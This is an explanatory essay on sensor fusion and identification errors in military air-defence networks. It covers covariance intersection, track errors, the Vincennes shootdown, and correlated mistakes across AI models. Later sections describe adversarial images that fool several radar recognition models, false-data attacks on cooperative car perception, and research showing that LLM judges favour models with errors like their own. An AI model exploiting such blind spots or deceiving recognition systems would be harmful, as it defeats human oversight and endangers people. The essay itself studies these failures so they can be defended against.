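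Tags also take up space. If twenty units each measure an aircraft every four seconds, its track will have 3,000 tags after ten minutes. Designers can drop old tags or tag measurements in batches, but the system will then miss some repeats. More importantly, every system and person along the way must keep the tags. Tactical data links such as Link 16 pass on a final identity, and Bodenmüller complains that the receiving unit cannot assess what it was based on. He would rather have units exchange the likelihoods from each source. A human report also needs a tag that records whether the observer saw the aircraft through binoculars or on the shared display.

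### Covariance intersection

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published covariance intersection (CI) in 1997 for cases where nobody knows how two estimates are related. The formula is almost the same as for independent estimates, but it divides a total weight of 1 between them:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

fused position = P × (ω x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/P₂)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually picks the value that gives the smallest stated error. If two reports each have a variance of 4, then 1/P = ω/4 + (1 − ω)/4 = 1/4 for any ω, so the fused variance P is also 4, and it stays at 4 however many times the same report arrives. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses a similar example to show why fused estimates should not be treated as more precise when the correlation is unknown.

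The drawback is that CI gives the same answer when the reports are independent and the variance should be 2. Forsling and colleagues work through a case with variances of 1 and 4. Naive fusion would give a variance of 0.8. With CI, P = 1/(ω + (1 − ω)/4), which is smallest at ω = 1, so P = 1 and the second report has no effect. But the second report could be a copy of the first with noise added by a relay, in which case it contains nothing new and 1 is the right answer. CI has to allow for that possibility because nothing in the data excludes it.

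CI helps more when sensors are accurate in different directions. Suppose one radar has a variance of 1 from north to south and 25 from east to west, and another radar has the reverse. With equal weights, CI gives a variance of 1.92 in both directions. Fusion that assumes independent errors would give half that, 0.96, but 1.92 is still far below the 25 each radar has in its weaker direction. Sensors that view an aircraft from different angles are therefore much more useful to CI than sensors placed side by side.

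Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, proved that covariance intersection gives the tightest guaranteed bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. The proof doesn't extend to three or more. Fusing estimates one at a time can also lose accuracy. In an example with three two-dimensional estimates, Forsling and colleagues got a total variance of 8.41 by fusing them one after another and 7.89 by fusing all three at once. Reports in a live network tend to arrive one by one, so some loss is likely. Repeated use of covariance intersection over time can also make the stated errors larger than necessary.

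Engineers often know something about the dependence, and several variants of CI use that knowledge. Split CI divides each estimate's variance into a part known to be independent and a part that may be shared, and inflates only the second. For D, each incoming estimate has a variance of 2, of which 1 comes from the sender's own measurement and 1 from A's. With ω = ½, the shared part doubles, so each estimate is treated as having a variance of 1 + 2 = 3. Fusing the two gives a variance of 1.5, which is the true value. The table compares the methods for D.

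| How D combines the two estimates | Stated variance | True variance |
|---|---|---|
| As if independent | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| With the stored covariance | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Subtracting A's original report | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Covariance intersection, equal weights | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Split covariance intersection | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Split CI does well here because D has the correct split. If B wrongly labelled A's measurement as its own, the method would be overconfident again. *Inverse Covariance Intersection*, by Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck, proposes another less cautious alternative for estimates that contain the same information. Research on both variants continued in 2025 with *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection*, on correlated components, and *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*.

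CI also has a version for probabilities, which raises one unit's belief to the power ω and the other's to the power 1 − ω, multiplies them, and rescales the result. Two copies of a 31 percent belief still give 31 percent, but so do two independent 31 percent reports, which should together give 64 percent. A crew facing a real attacker would then need stronger evidence, or more time, before it could identify the aircraft as hostile. Using CI for identification therefore prevents some mistaken attacks but misses some attackers, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the threat.

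Recent robotics work routinely uses covariance intersection (CI) to combine position estimates. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), each drone keeps its own track of every target's position and velocity. It sends the other drones only the position and its uncertainty, and CI merges the tracks. The paper attributes the correlations to shared priors, overlapping observations, common motion models and relayed information, much the same causes as in a military network. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data Can Improve* (2026) covers cars that combine their own tracks with tracks received by radio. It recommends CI especially where the correlation is unknown. In both uses, the system must first decide which tracks belong to the same object, and CI does not correct a wrong match.

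### Why caution does not remove a shared bias

CI's guarantee holds only if each incoming estimate is already conservative, meaning that its reported variance is at least as large as its true mean squared error, including any constant offset. Suppose two radars each report a variance of 0.25 km², or a standard deviation of half a kilometre, but both use a faulty coordinate conversion that moves every object 2 km east. CI then gives a variance of 0.25 km² around a position that is 2 km off. The guarantee would hold only if each radar reported a variance of at least 0.25 + 2² = 4.25 km², which its engineers could arrange only if they had allowed for such a fault.

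Some variants of CI give the inputs a total weight of less than 1, which lets them cope with one input that understates its error. But they have to work out from the data how far to lower that total, and two estimates with the same offset agree perfectly, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

Monitoring can also miss an error that all the sensors share. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, advises engineers to check continually whether actual errors match the stated ones. One way is to divide the squared difference between prediction and measurement by its expected variance. For a single coordinate, this ratio should average about 1. In the listening station example, counting one report three times would raise it to about 3 once the precise radar was used, which is a clear warning. But if all the sensors share the 2-kilometre offset, predictions and measurements shift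 by the same amount and the ratio stays near 1. An outside reference would reveal the offset. This could be a friendly aircraft that reports its own position from satellite navigation, provided that position doesn't go through the same faulty conversion.

Learned detectors add shared bias to the problem of double counting. A detector that marks a vehicle as a missile launcher usually attaches a score, such as 0.9, but that score isn't a likelihood ratio, which engineers have to measure by testing the detector on labelled images. If it reports a launcher for 80 percent of launchers and 20 percent of farm vehicles, its report has a likelihood ratio of 4. That ratio holds for vehicles like those in the test. If the detector still reports 80 percent of launchers in a new area but also reports a launcher for half the farm vehicles, the true ratio is only 1.6, and a prior probability of 10 percent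 should rise to 15 percent, not 31.

The detector also reports on every frame of video. If the model mistakes a tractor for a launcher in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, since the vehicle is the same and the light and angle have hardly changed. Multiplying the ratios from ten such reports, each with a ratio of 4, raises a 10 percent prior to more than 99.99 percent, even though one drone has watched one tractor for less than a second. A second drone with the same model could add ten more reports of the same mistake. The probability version of CI would hold the figure at 31 percent, which is far safer but still too high for a tractor. Lowering it further would take evidence from something other than the model, such as a person who looks at the image or a sensor that responds to a different property of the vehicle.

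## How a wrong track or identity spreads through a network

A network can also attach a report to the wrong object, place or time. Covariance intersection and the other fusion methods don't correct this mistake.

### Merged, split and swapped tracks

Two aircraft merge into one track when a sensor or a program can't tell them apart. A radar beam one degree wide covers about 2.6 km at a range of 150 km, so two aircraft flying 500 metres apart may produce a single detection. A ship using that radar then sends the network one track with one identity. If one aircraft is an airliner that answers IFF and the other is a fighter that doesn't, every other unit sees one civilian aircraft. A closer radar, or one that views the pair from another angle, could reveal the second aircraft. Units sometimes merge aircraft on purpose. The Joint SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture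 (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003), which sets out how US forces measure an air picture, describes formation tracks that, unlike accidental mergers, include the number of aircraft they represent.

The opposite error, one aircraft shown as two, usually begins when the software fails to match two units' tracks and each unit gives its own track a number. Other units then receive two tracks, and a missile fired at the false one may home in on the real aircraft beside it. Two tracks that stay the same distance apart and turn at the same moment may be duplicates, especially if a third radar detects only one aircraft. On Link 16, a unit that recognises the duplicate can send a correlation message, after which the network keeps one number and drops the other. If the tracks were in fact two aircraft, the message causes every unit on the network to show them as one.

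Swapped identities are harder to notice. Suppose a friendly and a hostile aircraft cross paths, and the tracker assigns each one's next detections to the other's track. The number and positions of the tracks are still correct, but the friendly label now follows the hostile aircraft and vice versa. Other units receive two smooth tracks with no gap or extra symbol. Information about each aircraft is stored under its track number, so a pilot's earlier visual identification also moves to the wrong aircraft. A new IFF interrogation could expose the swap, as could a position report from the friendly aircraft that matches the track marked hostile.

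### Faults that move many tracks

To place a detection on a map, the software needs the radar antenna's position and heading, and the time. An error in any of these affects every track the radar supplies.

A heading error rotates the whole picture around the ship. An error of one degree displaces an aircraft at a range of 100 km by about 1.7 km, and one at 20 km by about 350 metres. An error in the ship's own position moves everything by the same distance in the same direction. A clock error shifts each object along its course in proportion to its speed, so five seconds displaces an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second by 1.25 km but does not move an oil platform. Engineers can use these patterns to find the cause if they have a reliable reference to compare the tracks with, such as a fixed landmark.

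When a radar is misaligned, other units receive wrong coordinates, often with a high quality rating because the radar's random error is small. Accurate radars can make this worse because the gate for matching their tracks is narrower. If two radars each have a random error of 100 metres, a gate of three standard deviations matches their tracks only when they are within about 420 metres of each other. A one-degree misalignment shifts a track by more than that at any range beyond about 24 km, so the network will start showing single aircraft as two.

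Link 16 ties its members together more closely, because they share time and can share navigation. One unit supplies the network's time, according to the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a US military handbook that uses an older name for Link 16. The radios also measure how long each other's messages take to arrive, which gives the distance between units at 300 metres per microsecond. If two or more units know their own positions independently and accurately, the network can work out everyone else's, which is very useful to an aircraft that has lost satellite navigation. But two ships that rely on the same faulty satellite signal are not independent, and they could pass their error to units that did not have it.

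Suppose such a fault moves every unit's position, and therefore every track, 2 km east. The positions that friendly aircraft report would not reveal the shift, because they contain the same error. The fault matters because air corridors, borders and protected sites have fixed coordinates. An airliner flying 1 km inside the eastern edge of its corridor would appear 1 km outside it on every screen. A ship could discover the shift by taking a radar bearing and range to a known point on the coast, or by checking its inertial navigation system, which works without outside signals.

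Old data can mislead in a similar way. The position was correct when a sensor reported it, but other units receive it as the present position. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 15 km in a minute, and a display that assumes straight flight will move the aircraft's symbol in the wrong direction if the pilot has turned. The time of the last detection would show that the data is old, unless someone has typed the report into another system that stamps it with the time of entry. Link 16 rates track quality from 0 to 15, and a rating of 0 marks a track that doesn't come from a live sensor, but this helps operators only if their display shows the rating.

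### One reporter for each track

Link 16's rule against duplicates gives one unit reporting responsibility for each track. A unit that detects an aircraft first checks whether it matches a track already on the network. If it doesn't, the unit assigns a number and starts reporting. If it does, the unit takes over only if its own track quality is better than the rating it has received by a set margin. The margin stops two units with similar ratings from constantly replacing each other. A unit can also take over when the existing reports stop.

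Track quality measures how accurately a unit knows the aircraft's position, not how well it knows what the aircraft is. The top rating requires accuracy better than 50 feet. A cruiser with an excellent radar and a faulty interrogator could therefore become the reporter for an aircraft that had just answered a frigate's IFF challenge.

Link 16 has a procedure for such conflicts. The frigate sends a message saying that its identification differs from the cruiser's, and a separate type of message covers differences in IFF data. These messages alert the operators, who compare their evidence, usually by voice. If they can't agree, an officer with authority over identification decides and orders the label changed, and the other units apply the change. This works well if the frigate has better evidence and the officer has time to hear it. If the officer chooses wrongly, the order puts the wrong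 label on the only display that was right.

The procedure also needs another unit that can dispute the reporter's track. Suppose twenty units share the picture but only three, including the reporter, detect the aircraft with their own sensors. At most two units can then contradict the reporter from direct evidence. The other seventeen rely on the reporter for the aircraft's position and, unless another unit objects, its identity. The rule greatly reduces duplicate tracks and the double counting they cause, but it also spreads the reporter's mistakes to those seventeen units.

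When responsibility for a track passes from a ship with a misaligned radar to one without, the track jumps sideways, which can expose the fault. Software can also check whether units follow the reporting rules. Peraton, a defence contractor, sells a test system that flags improper transfers of responsibility, tracks that two units report at once, and units that drop a track they are not responsible for. It also flags identities that conflict with IFF values. Only this last check can help show whether an identity is right, since a unit can follow every reporting rule while sending a wrong one.

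### Measuring whether the picture is right

The Joint SIAP System Engineering Task Force defined separate measures for these faults. Suppose ten aircraft are in an area, and every unit displays the same eleven tracks. Two aircraft have merged into one track, which counts for only one of them. Another aircraft has two tracks, and one track matches no aircraft at all. An airliner has a hostile label, and a common fault has moved everything 2 km east. The measures would then be:

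| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | aircraft with a track ÷ all aircraft | 9/10 = 90% |
| Clarity: ambiguity | tracks that belong to an aircraft ÷ aircraft with a track | 10/9 = 1.11 (ideally 1) |
| Clarity: spurious tracks | tracks that match no aircraft ÷ all tracks | 1/11 = 9% |
| Continuity | changes of track number ÷ time tracked | 0 if no numbers change |
| Accuracy | root-mean-square distance between track and aircraft | about 2 km |
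| Identity correctness | correctly identified aircraft ÷ aircraft with a track | 8/9 = 89% |
| Commonality | tracks that all units show alike ÷ tracks that any unit holds | 10/10 = 100% |

Commonality is perfect because it requires only that the units agree on each track's number, position and identity. The measure excludes the track that matches no aircraft. If one ship corrected the airliner's label and the others didn't, commonality would fall to 90 percent even though that ship's display had become more accurate.

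By default, the measure counts two positions as the same if they are within 5 minutes of latitude and longitude (5 minutes of latitude is about 9 km) and 20,000 feet of altitude. One ship could therefore show an aircraft climbing through 12,000 feet while another showed it at 7,800 feet, and the measure would treat the altitudes as matching.

The task force proposed commonality alongside other measures, most of which require knowing the aircraft's true positions and identities. When an exercise lacks this information, the task force suggests comparing participants' pictures with each other or checking each picture for consistency over time. These comparisons can find a ship whose picture differs from the rest, but they will miss an error that all the ships share.

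Averages can also hide a short but dangerous fault. If two of fifty aircraft have swapped identities for one minute of an hour-long exercise, identity correctness for the hour is still 99.93 percent, even though that minute might be long enough for a crew to fire.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. All 290 people aboard the airliner died. The ship had Aegis, the Navy's most advanced air-defence system, and exchanged tracks with other units over Link 11, an older network than Link 16. The ship's tapes recorded what its sensors measured, what it sent and many of the buttons its crew pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*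 (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared these records with the crew's testimony.

The cruiser Vincennes detected the airliner at 06:47 Greenwich time and reported it as track 4474. A minute later the frigate Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. The cruiser's computer correctly recognised the duplicate, kept reporting responsibility, adopted the frigate's number and sent an instruction to drop 4474 from the network. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the network and reused 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 nautical miles away. Link 11 had fewer than 4,000 track numbers, while Link 16 has about half a million, so accidental reuse should be less common now.

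The wrong identity had a different origin. Under standing orders, the crew first labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" because it came from Iran. The identification supervisor then selected it on his screen while it was still near Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The range setting on his IFF equipment did not move with the selected track, so it stayed on the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. During that time he saw a Mode II reply, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he attributed this reply from another aircraft to the airliner. Fogarty concluded that it could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. The ship's main computer record for the airliner contained only the Mode III code 6760, which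 the flight was in fact transmitting.

The altitude reports also came to differ from the recorded data:

| Time | Recorded data for Flight 655 | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 nautical miles; Mode III only | Mode II reply, possible F-14 |
| 06:52 | 9,200 feet at 22 nautical miles, climbing | One operator remembered a descent between 25 and 20 miles |
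| 06:53 | 11,000 feet at 15 nautical miles, climbing | Another remembered 7,700 feet at that range |
| 06:54 | About 12,000 feet, climbing at 380 knots | The identification supervisor remembered 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots |

The captain turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The first missile struck 38 seconds later, with the airliner at 13,500 feet and still climbing.

### Where the report of a descent came from

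One explanation is that somebody looked up the old track number. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain asks for an update on 4474 and hears that it is descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet that now had the number. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, explores the same possibility using the unclassified data from Fogarty's inquiry. The speed supports this explanation, since Flight 655 was flying at about 380 knots, but the system showed 448 when an operator aboard Vincennes briefly selected 4474.

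The timing is less convincing. According to the U.S. Department of Defense timeline, 4474 had left the cruiser's system no later than about 06:53:45, and the altitudes the captain heard over the internal voice circuit were correct until about then. Some of the crew remembered a descent before that, when 4474 was still in the system, but the timeline includes only that one operator selecting the number, for five seconds. Investigators couldn't recover what the captain and his two main advisers had selected on their own consoles, so the tapes can't settle the question.

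Fogarty found that Link 11 had never used 4131 for two aircraft at once and concluded that no track crossover had occurred. This rules out one kind of network fault, but a person may still have used the discarded number. He suggested that the operator who called out the altitudes had confused them with ranges, which were falling as the airliner approached, or had passed only ranges that others took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists thought that stress had led the operator to fit the data to an attack he already expected. Fogarty traced one memory of 7,800 feet to the moments after the missiles hit, when the airliner was falling through that height. Misreading under stress seems the safer explanation, though the matching speed is hard to dismiss.

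### What the other ships knew

Vincennes sent the aircraft's correct altitudes over the Link 11 network: 8,500 feet, then 10,500, 12,500, 13,000 and 13,500. But it reported the mistaken F-14 identification to the regional commander by voice. He had no usable live data link, so he couldn't check the claim. He agreed that the ship could engage if it warned the aircraft first.

Vincennes also told the aircraft carrier Forrestal by voice that 4131 was an F-14, and the carrier replied that it held the track. The carrier's E-2C radar aircraft had seen 4131 only over the link and never had any radar, IFF or emissions data on it. The reply sounded like confirmation, but it may have meant only that the carrier had received what Vincennes was sending.

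Sides had much better evidence, because it was tracking the airliner with its own radar. Two of its crew read the transponder code and judged that it was a flight carrying pilgrims. They said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who didn't remember it. The frigate's captain, David Carlson, saw the aircraft climbing and decided it was no threat. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* also notes that track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Carlson's independent assessment was right, but according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not pass it on because he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture.

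Aboard Vincennes, the captain's chief air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on his console but relied on his colleagues' calls instead. He later said, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". This was nearly the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if the ship's computer had been his only source.

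The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it would have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield during a battle and not answering warnings. He also argued that the crew would have treated it as a possible enemy even without the F-14 label. Crist ordered a correction to the standing instruction that every track from Iran be classified at first as an assumed enemy.

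Fogarty recommended that the large displays be able to show altitude and that the IFF range setting follow the selected track. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the cruisers' displays. These changes would help a crew see what its own system had measured. They would not have brought Carlson's assessment to the captain of Vincennes, because Link 11 was already sending both ships the same track and the disagreement was about what it meant.

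## When many systems use the same AI model

The two US ships near Flight 655 shared one track but disagreed about what it meant. With AI recognition, by contrast, drones that film different vehicles can make the same mistake because they carry copies of one model.

A trained model is a fixed calculation that tends to give similar labels to similar images. If its training set contained few tractors with long trailers, every copy of the model may mistake such a tractor for a launcher, whichever drone films it. Running the model again rarely helps. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) repeatedly asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to identify the objects in the same picture. In the detection tests, 76 to 99 percent of the objects that a model missed were missing from every repeated answer. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models followed paths through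 an image and answered with a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of one model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 percent of the time. Random errors would almost never match, because there are so many possible sequences.

### Why separately built models share mistakes

Models from different companies can also fail together. Developers often train on the same public images, so if a public data set mislabels a vehicle, every model trained on it can learn the error. Many developers also adapt the same openly available base model. Similar designs and training methods can lead models to rely on similar cues. Some inputs, such as a half-hidden vehicle in fog, are hard for any model.

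Radar recognition is one field where models share training data. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Classifiers for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) describes the field as "exceedingly dependent" on MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles from the 1990s. Two models that learned only from MSTAR have seen the same vehicles, so they probably have many of the same gaps, whoever built them.

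Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied groups of decision-makers that rely on one algorithm, which they compared to a region that grows a single crop. They showed that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even without an unexpected shock and even if the algorithm is more accurate for any one member. The result concerns settings such as hiring, where firms compete for the same people. It doesn't apply directly to air-defence units, which don't compete for aircraft in that way.

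Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea to systems that share only some components. They divided the rate at which all systems failed the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio on three data sets. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, which surprised the researchers and depended heavily on how developers adapted the model. Training only a new final layer led to more shared failures than adjusting the whole model. Two armies that start from the same base model might therefore share fewer errors if each retrains the whole model on its own images.

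Raghavan has since taken a milder view of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that the common objections fail and that the remaining ones are not decisive in general. They doubt, for instance, that using a single algorithm makes a person more likely to be rejected everywhere. Their cases are again civilian, such as lending and criminal justice, but the pilot flying home past twenty air-defence units was also safer with one shared picture than with twenty separate ones.

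### How to compute error agreement

Error agreement is the extent to which two models make mistakes on the same cases, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Computing it requires both models' answers to the same test. For example, two models might each label 1,000 images, with an accuracy of 90 percent:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 860 | 40 |
| Model A wrong | 40 | 60 |

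Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of images on which the models are both right or both wrong, here 0.86 + 0.06 = 0.92. "Expected" is the share for two independent models with the same accuracy, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This gives k = 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. A k of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. If both models are equally accurate, k equals the correlation r between their errors. The ratio Bommasani and colleagues used would be 6, because the models fail together on 60 images and independent models would be expected to fail together on 10.

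Neither number shows whether the models gave the same wrong answer. If one model labels a tractor as a launcher and the other labels it as a truck, the conflict may alert an operator. If both label it as a launcher, the second model seems to confirm the first. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, therefore counts only identical answers as agreement. It can also account for the probability a model gives each answer. Suppose there are four possible labels, and the models chose the same wrong one for 45 of the 60 images. Observed agreement falls to 0.86 + 0.045 = 0.905. When two independent models are both wrong, they would choose the same one of the three wrong labels a third of the time, so expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813. CAPA is then about 0.49.

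A simpler measure is how often the models agree when both are wrong. They agree in 45 of 60 such cases, or 75 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

### Measurements on language models

The measurements with the most data come from language models, because public leaderboards hold thousands of their answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied the simpler measure, how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, to multiple-choice questions. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, it was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent by chance.

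They also estimated what makes two models more alike. On Helm, having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points, while having accuracy one standard deviation above average in both models raised it by more than 13. On Hugging Face, a shared base architecture added almost 8 points, a shared developer almost 7 and high accuracy about 5. Shared origins therefore matter, but a buyer can't rely on them to predict whether two models will make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

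Goel and colleagues found the same link with accuracy when they sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy, so the better models made more similar mistakes. Similar mistakes also make it harder to use one model to check another. In a separate test, nine models judged whether 39 models had answered questions correctly, without seeing the right answers. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51 percent against 41 percent on the multiple-choice version). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

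Panels of different models can also make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to judge whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The nine models' votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They agreed unanimously on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Majority voting was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model, and more elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered little of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

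Newer models show much the same pattern. Among six of the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models from Google, so changing supplier made practically no difference. The correlation between a strong model and a small openly available one was only 0.07, but the small models made many more mistakes.

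Models with correlated errors can still be the better choice. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers ranked applicants with language models. Employers hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, which made more correlated errors than a random selection of models but were more accurate.

### Hard questions or shared flaws

Some error agreement arises only because certain cases are hard. For example, 100 images in a set of 1,000 might be hard, and two models might each be wrong on 55 percent of the hard images and 5 percent of the easy ones, or 10 percent overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both models will be wrong on about 32 images, rather than the 10 expected if their errors were independent across the whole set, and k will be 0.25.

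In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But the method infers difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so a shared flaw can look like a hard question. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, those models' errors looked almost uncorrelated. Adding other companies' models, which got some of the same questions right, made the correlation visible again. The researchers concluded that the Hugging Face models share some errors that question difficulty doesn't explain, which follow developer and model family, and that the Helm data can't settle whether the models tested there do too.

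Kohli avoided this problem by measuring difficulty as how much people disagreed about the answer. Difficulty explained only about 7 percent of the panel's shortfall against independent voting, or 14 percent with a finer scale. Most of the shared errors were therefore not on sentences that people find ambiguous, though a question that is easy for people can still be hard for every current model.

An air-defence crew faces the same risk whether two models fail because of a shared flaw or because of fog, but the remedy differs. A model with different training might recognise a vehicle missing from the others' training data, whereas if fog has removed the detail from the image, the crew needs another sensor.

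Agreement also doesn't show which shared answers are wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tried to detect these errors from signals inside the models. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, its detectors scored 0.83 for statements about film reviews but between 0.54 and 0.68 on three other data sets. Detectors with these scores aren't reliable enough to use when approving a target.

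### Images, unfamiliar conditions and deception

Tests on images also find shared weaknesses, although they use a different measure. *HiBug2* (2025) compared four object detectors of different designs on street scenes. It sorted images of cars and pedestrians into groups with common features, then identified the 10 percent of groups on which each detector did worst. These worst groups overlapped by 86 percent on average, compared with about 10 percent if the detectors' weaknesses were unrelated. For three image classifiers, which name an object without locating it, the overlap was only 31 percent.

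The 86 percent is less alarming than it looks because the test scored how well each detector's box fitted the object. A shared failure could be a badly placed box around a small, distant car, which is a much smaller mistake than labelling the car a tank. The classifiers' 31 percent is more relevant to identification, and suggests that different models can have quite different weak spots there. Still, *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained vision-language models confidently gave the same wrong colour, or the same wrong answer about whether an object was present, while making little use of the image. These examples do not show how often such errors occur.

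Armed forces often have to use models in conditions that the training images did not cover. Snow changes the outline of a vehicle and the ground behind it. An infrared camera shows little contrast when a vehicle and the soil around it are at about the same temperature. A new type of vehicle is especially hard to classify because, if no data set contains it, no model has a label for it. Models that must choose from a fixed list are likely to label it as whatever it most resembles, and several models could easily make the same choice. Adding an "unknown" label helps only if the models apply it correctly.

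An opponent can also create such conditions on purpose. A decoy that imitates the features by which people recognise a launcher may deceive many models too, since they learned from labels that people supplied. Researchers have found that inputs altered to fool one model often fool others, an effect called transfer, so an opponent may not need a copy of a model to deceive it. In *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024), altered radar images of a tank misled ten recognition models, with an average success rate of 84 percent over one range of viewing angles and 48 percent over another. Two aircraft that view the same object from different directions may therefore not both be deceived, even if they carry the same model.

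### When one vehicle sends false data

Research on cooperative perception offers a civilian parallel to a shared operational picture. Cars exchange sensor data by radio so that each can detect objects around corners, and researchers test what happens when one car sends false data. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) considers attacks such as adding a phantom car to the scene. Earlier defences looked for inconsistencies in time or space, and they can't handle false data that obey the laws of physics. A phantom car also covers only about 10 square metres of a scene of more than 4,000, so two pictures can match almost everywhere and still differ on the one object that matters. In the proposed defence, honest vehicles exchange evidence of anomalies in small areas. They must do this quickly, because a full perception cycle may have to finish within a tenth of a second.

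A car can also check other cars' reports against its own view. *CP-Guard* (2024) divides the car's partners into two groups and compares each group's reports with what the car sees. If a group's reports are consistent with that view, the car accepts everyone in the group, and if not, it divides the group again. With sixteen partners, one of them malicious, repeated halving would find the malicious one in four rounds, or eight comparisons instead of sixteen. Unlike an earlier method, CP-Guard doesn't require knowing in advance what share of the partners is malicious. However, a car uses other cars' data mainly for places it can't see, where its own view is a poor standard, so it loses the benefit of sharing if it rejects everything it can't confirm.

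*All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) drops the assumption that any vehicle is trustworthy. Its method compares new data with results it accepted a moment earlier, and narrows down the attackers over many frames. The method is weakest at the start of an attack. If both of the groups it samples contain an attacker, it gives every vehicle a zero probability of being honest and needs more frames to tell which are honest. That delay may be acceptable on a road, but a missile crew may fire before the method identifies the attackers.

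Most of these checks work only if most nearby participants are right. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) warns that if several colluding attackers surround a car, a consistency check may exclude the honest vehicles. Plausibility checks, which compare a report with a model of what is physically possible, work without an honest majority, but their accuracy depends on how accurate that model is.

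Copies of one AI model can have the same effect as colluding attackers, without any intent to deceive. Suppose four drones watch a farm, and three of them carry a model that labels the tractor as a launcher. A majority check would reject the fourth drone's correct label. A plausibility check wouldn't catch the error either, because a launcher could well be in a field. Consistency checks are therefore better at finding one faulty or hostile participant than at finding an error that most participants share.

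The experiments also rest on limited data. *Collaborative Perception for Connected and Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that only one open data set of real vehicles sharing their perception existed at the time, so many methods depended on simulations and might not work as well on real roads.

### Errors in teams of language-model agents

Language models can work as agents, which take several steps and use tools to finish a task. One agent might read drone reports, another might read radio intercepts, and a third might write the commander's summary. How much an early error spreads depends partly on whether any agent checks the others' work.

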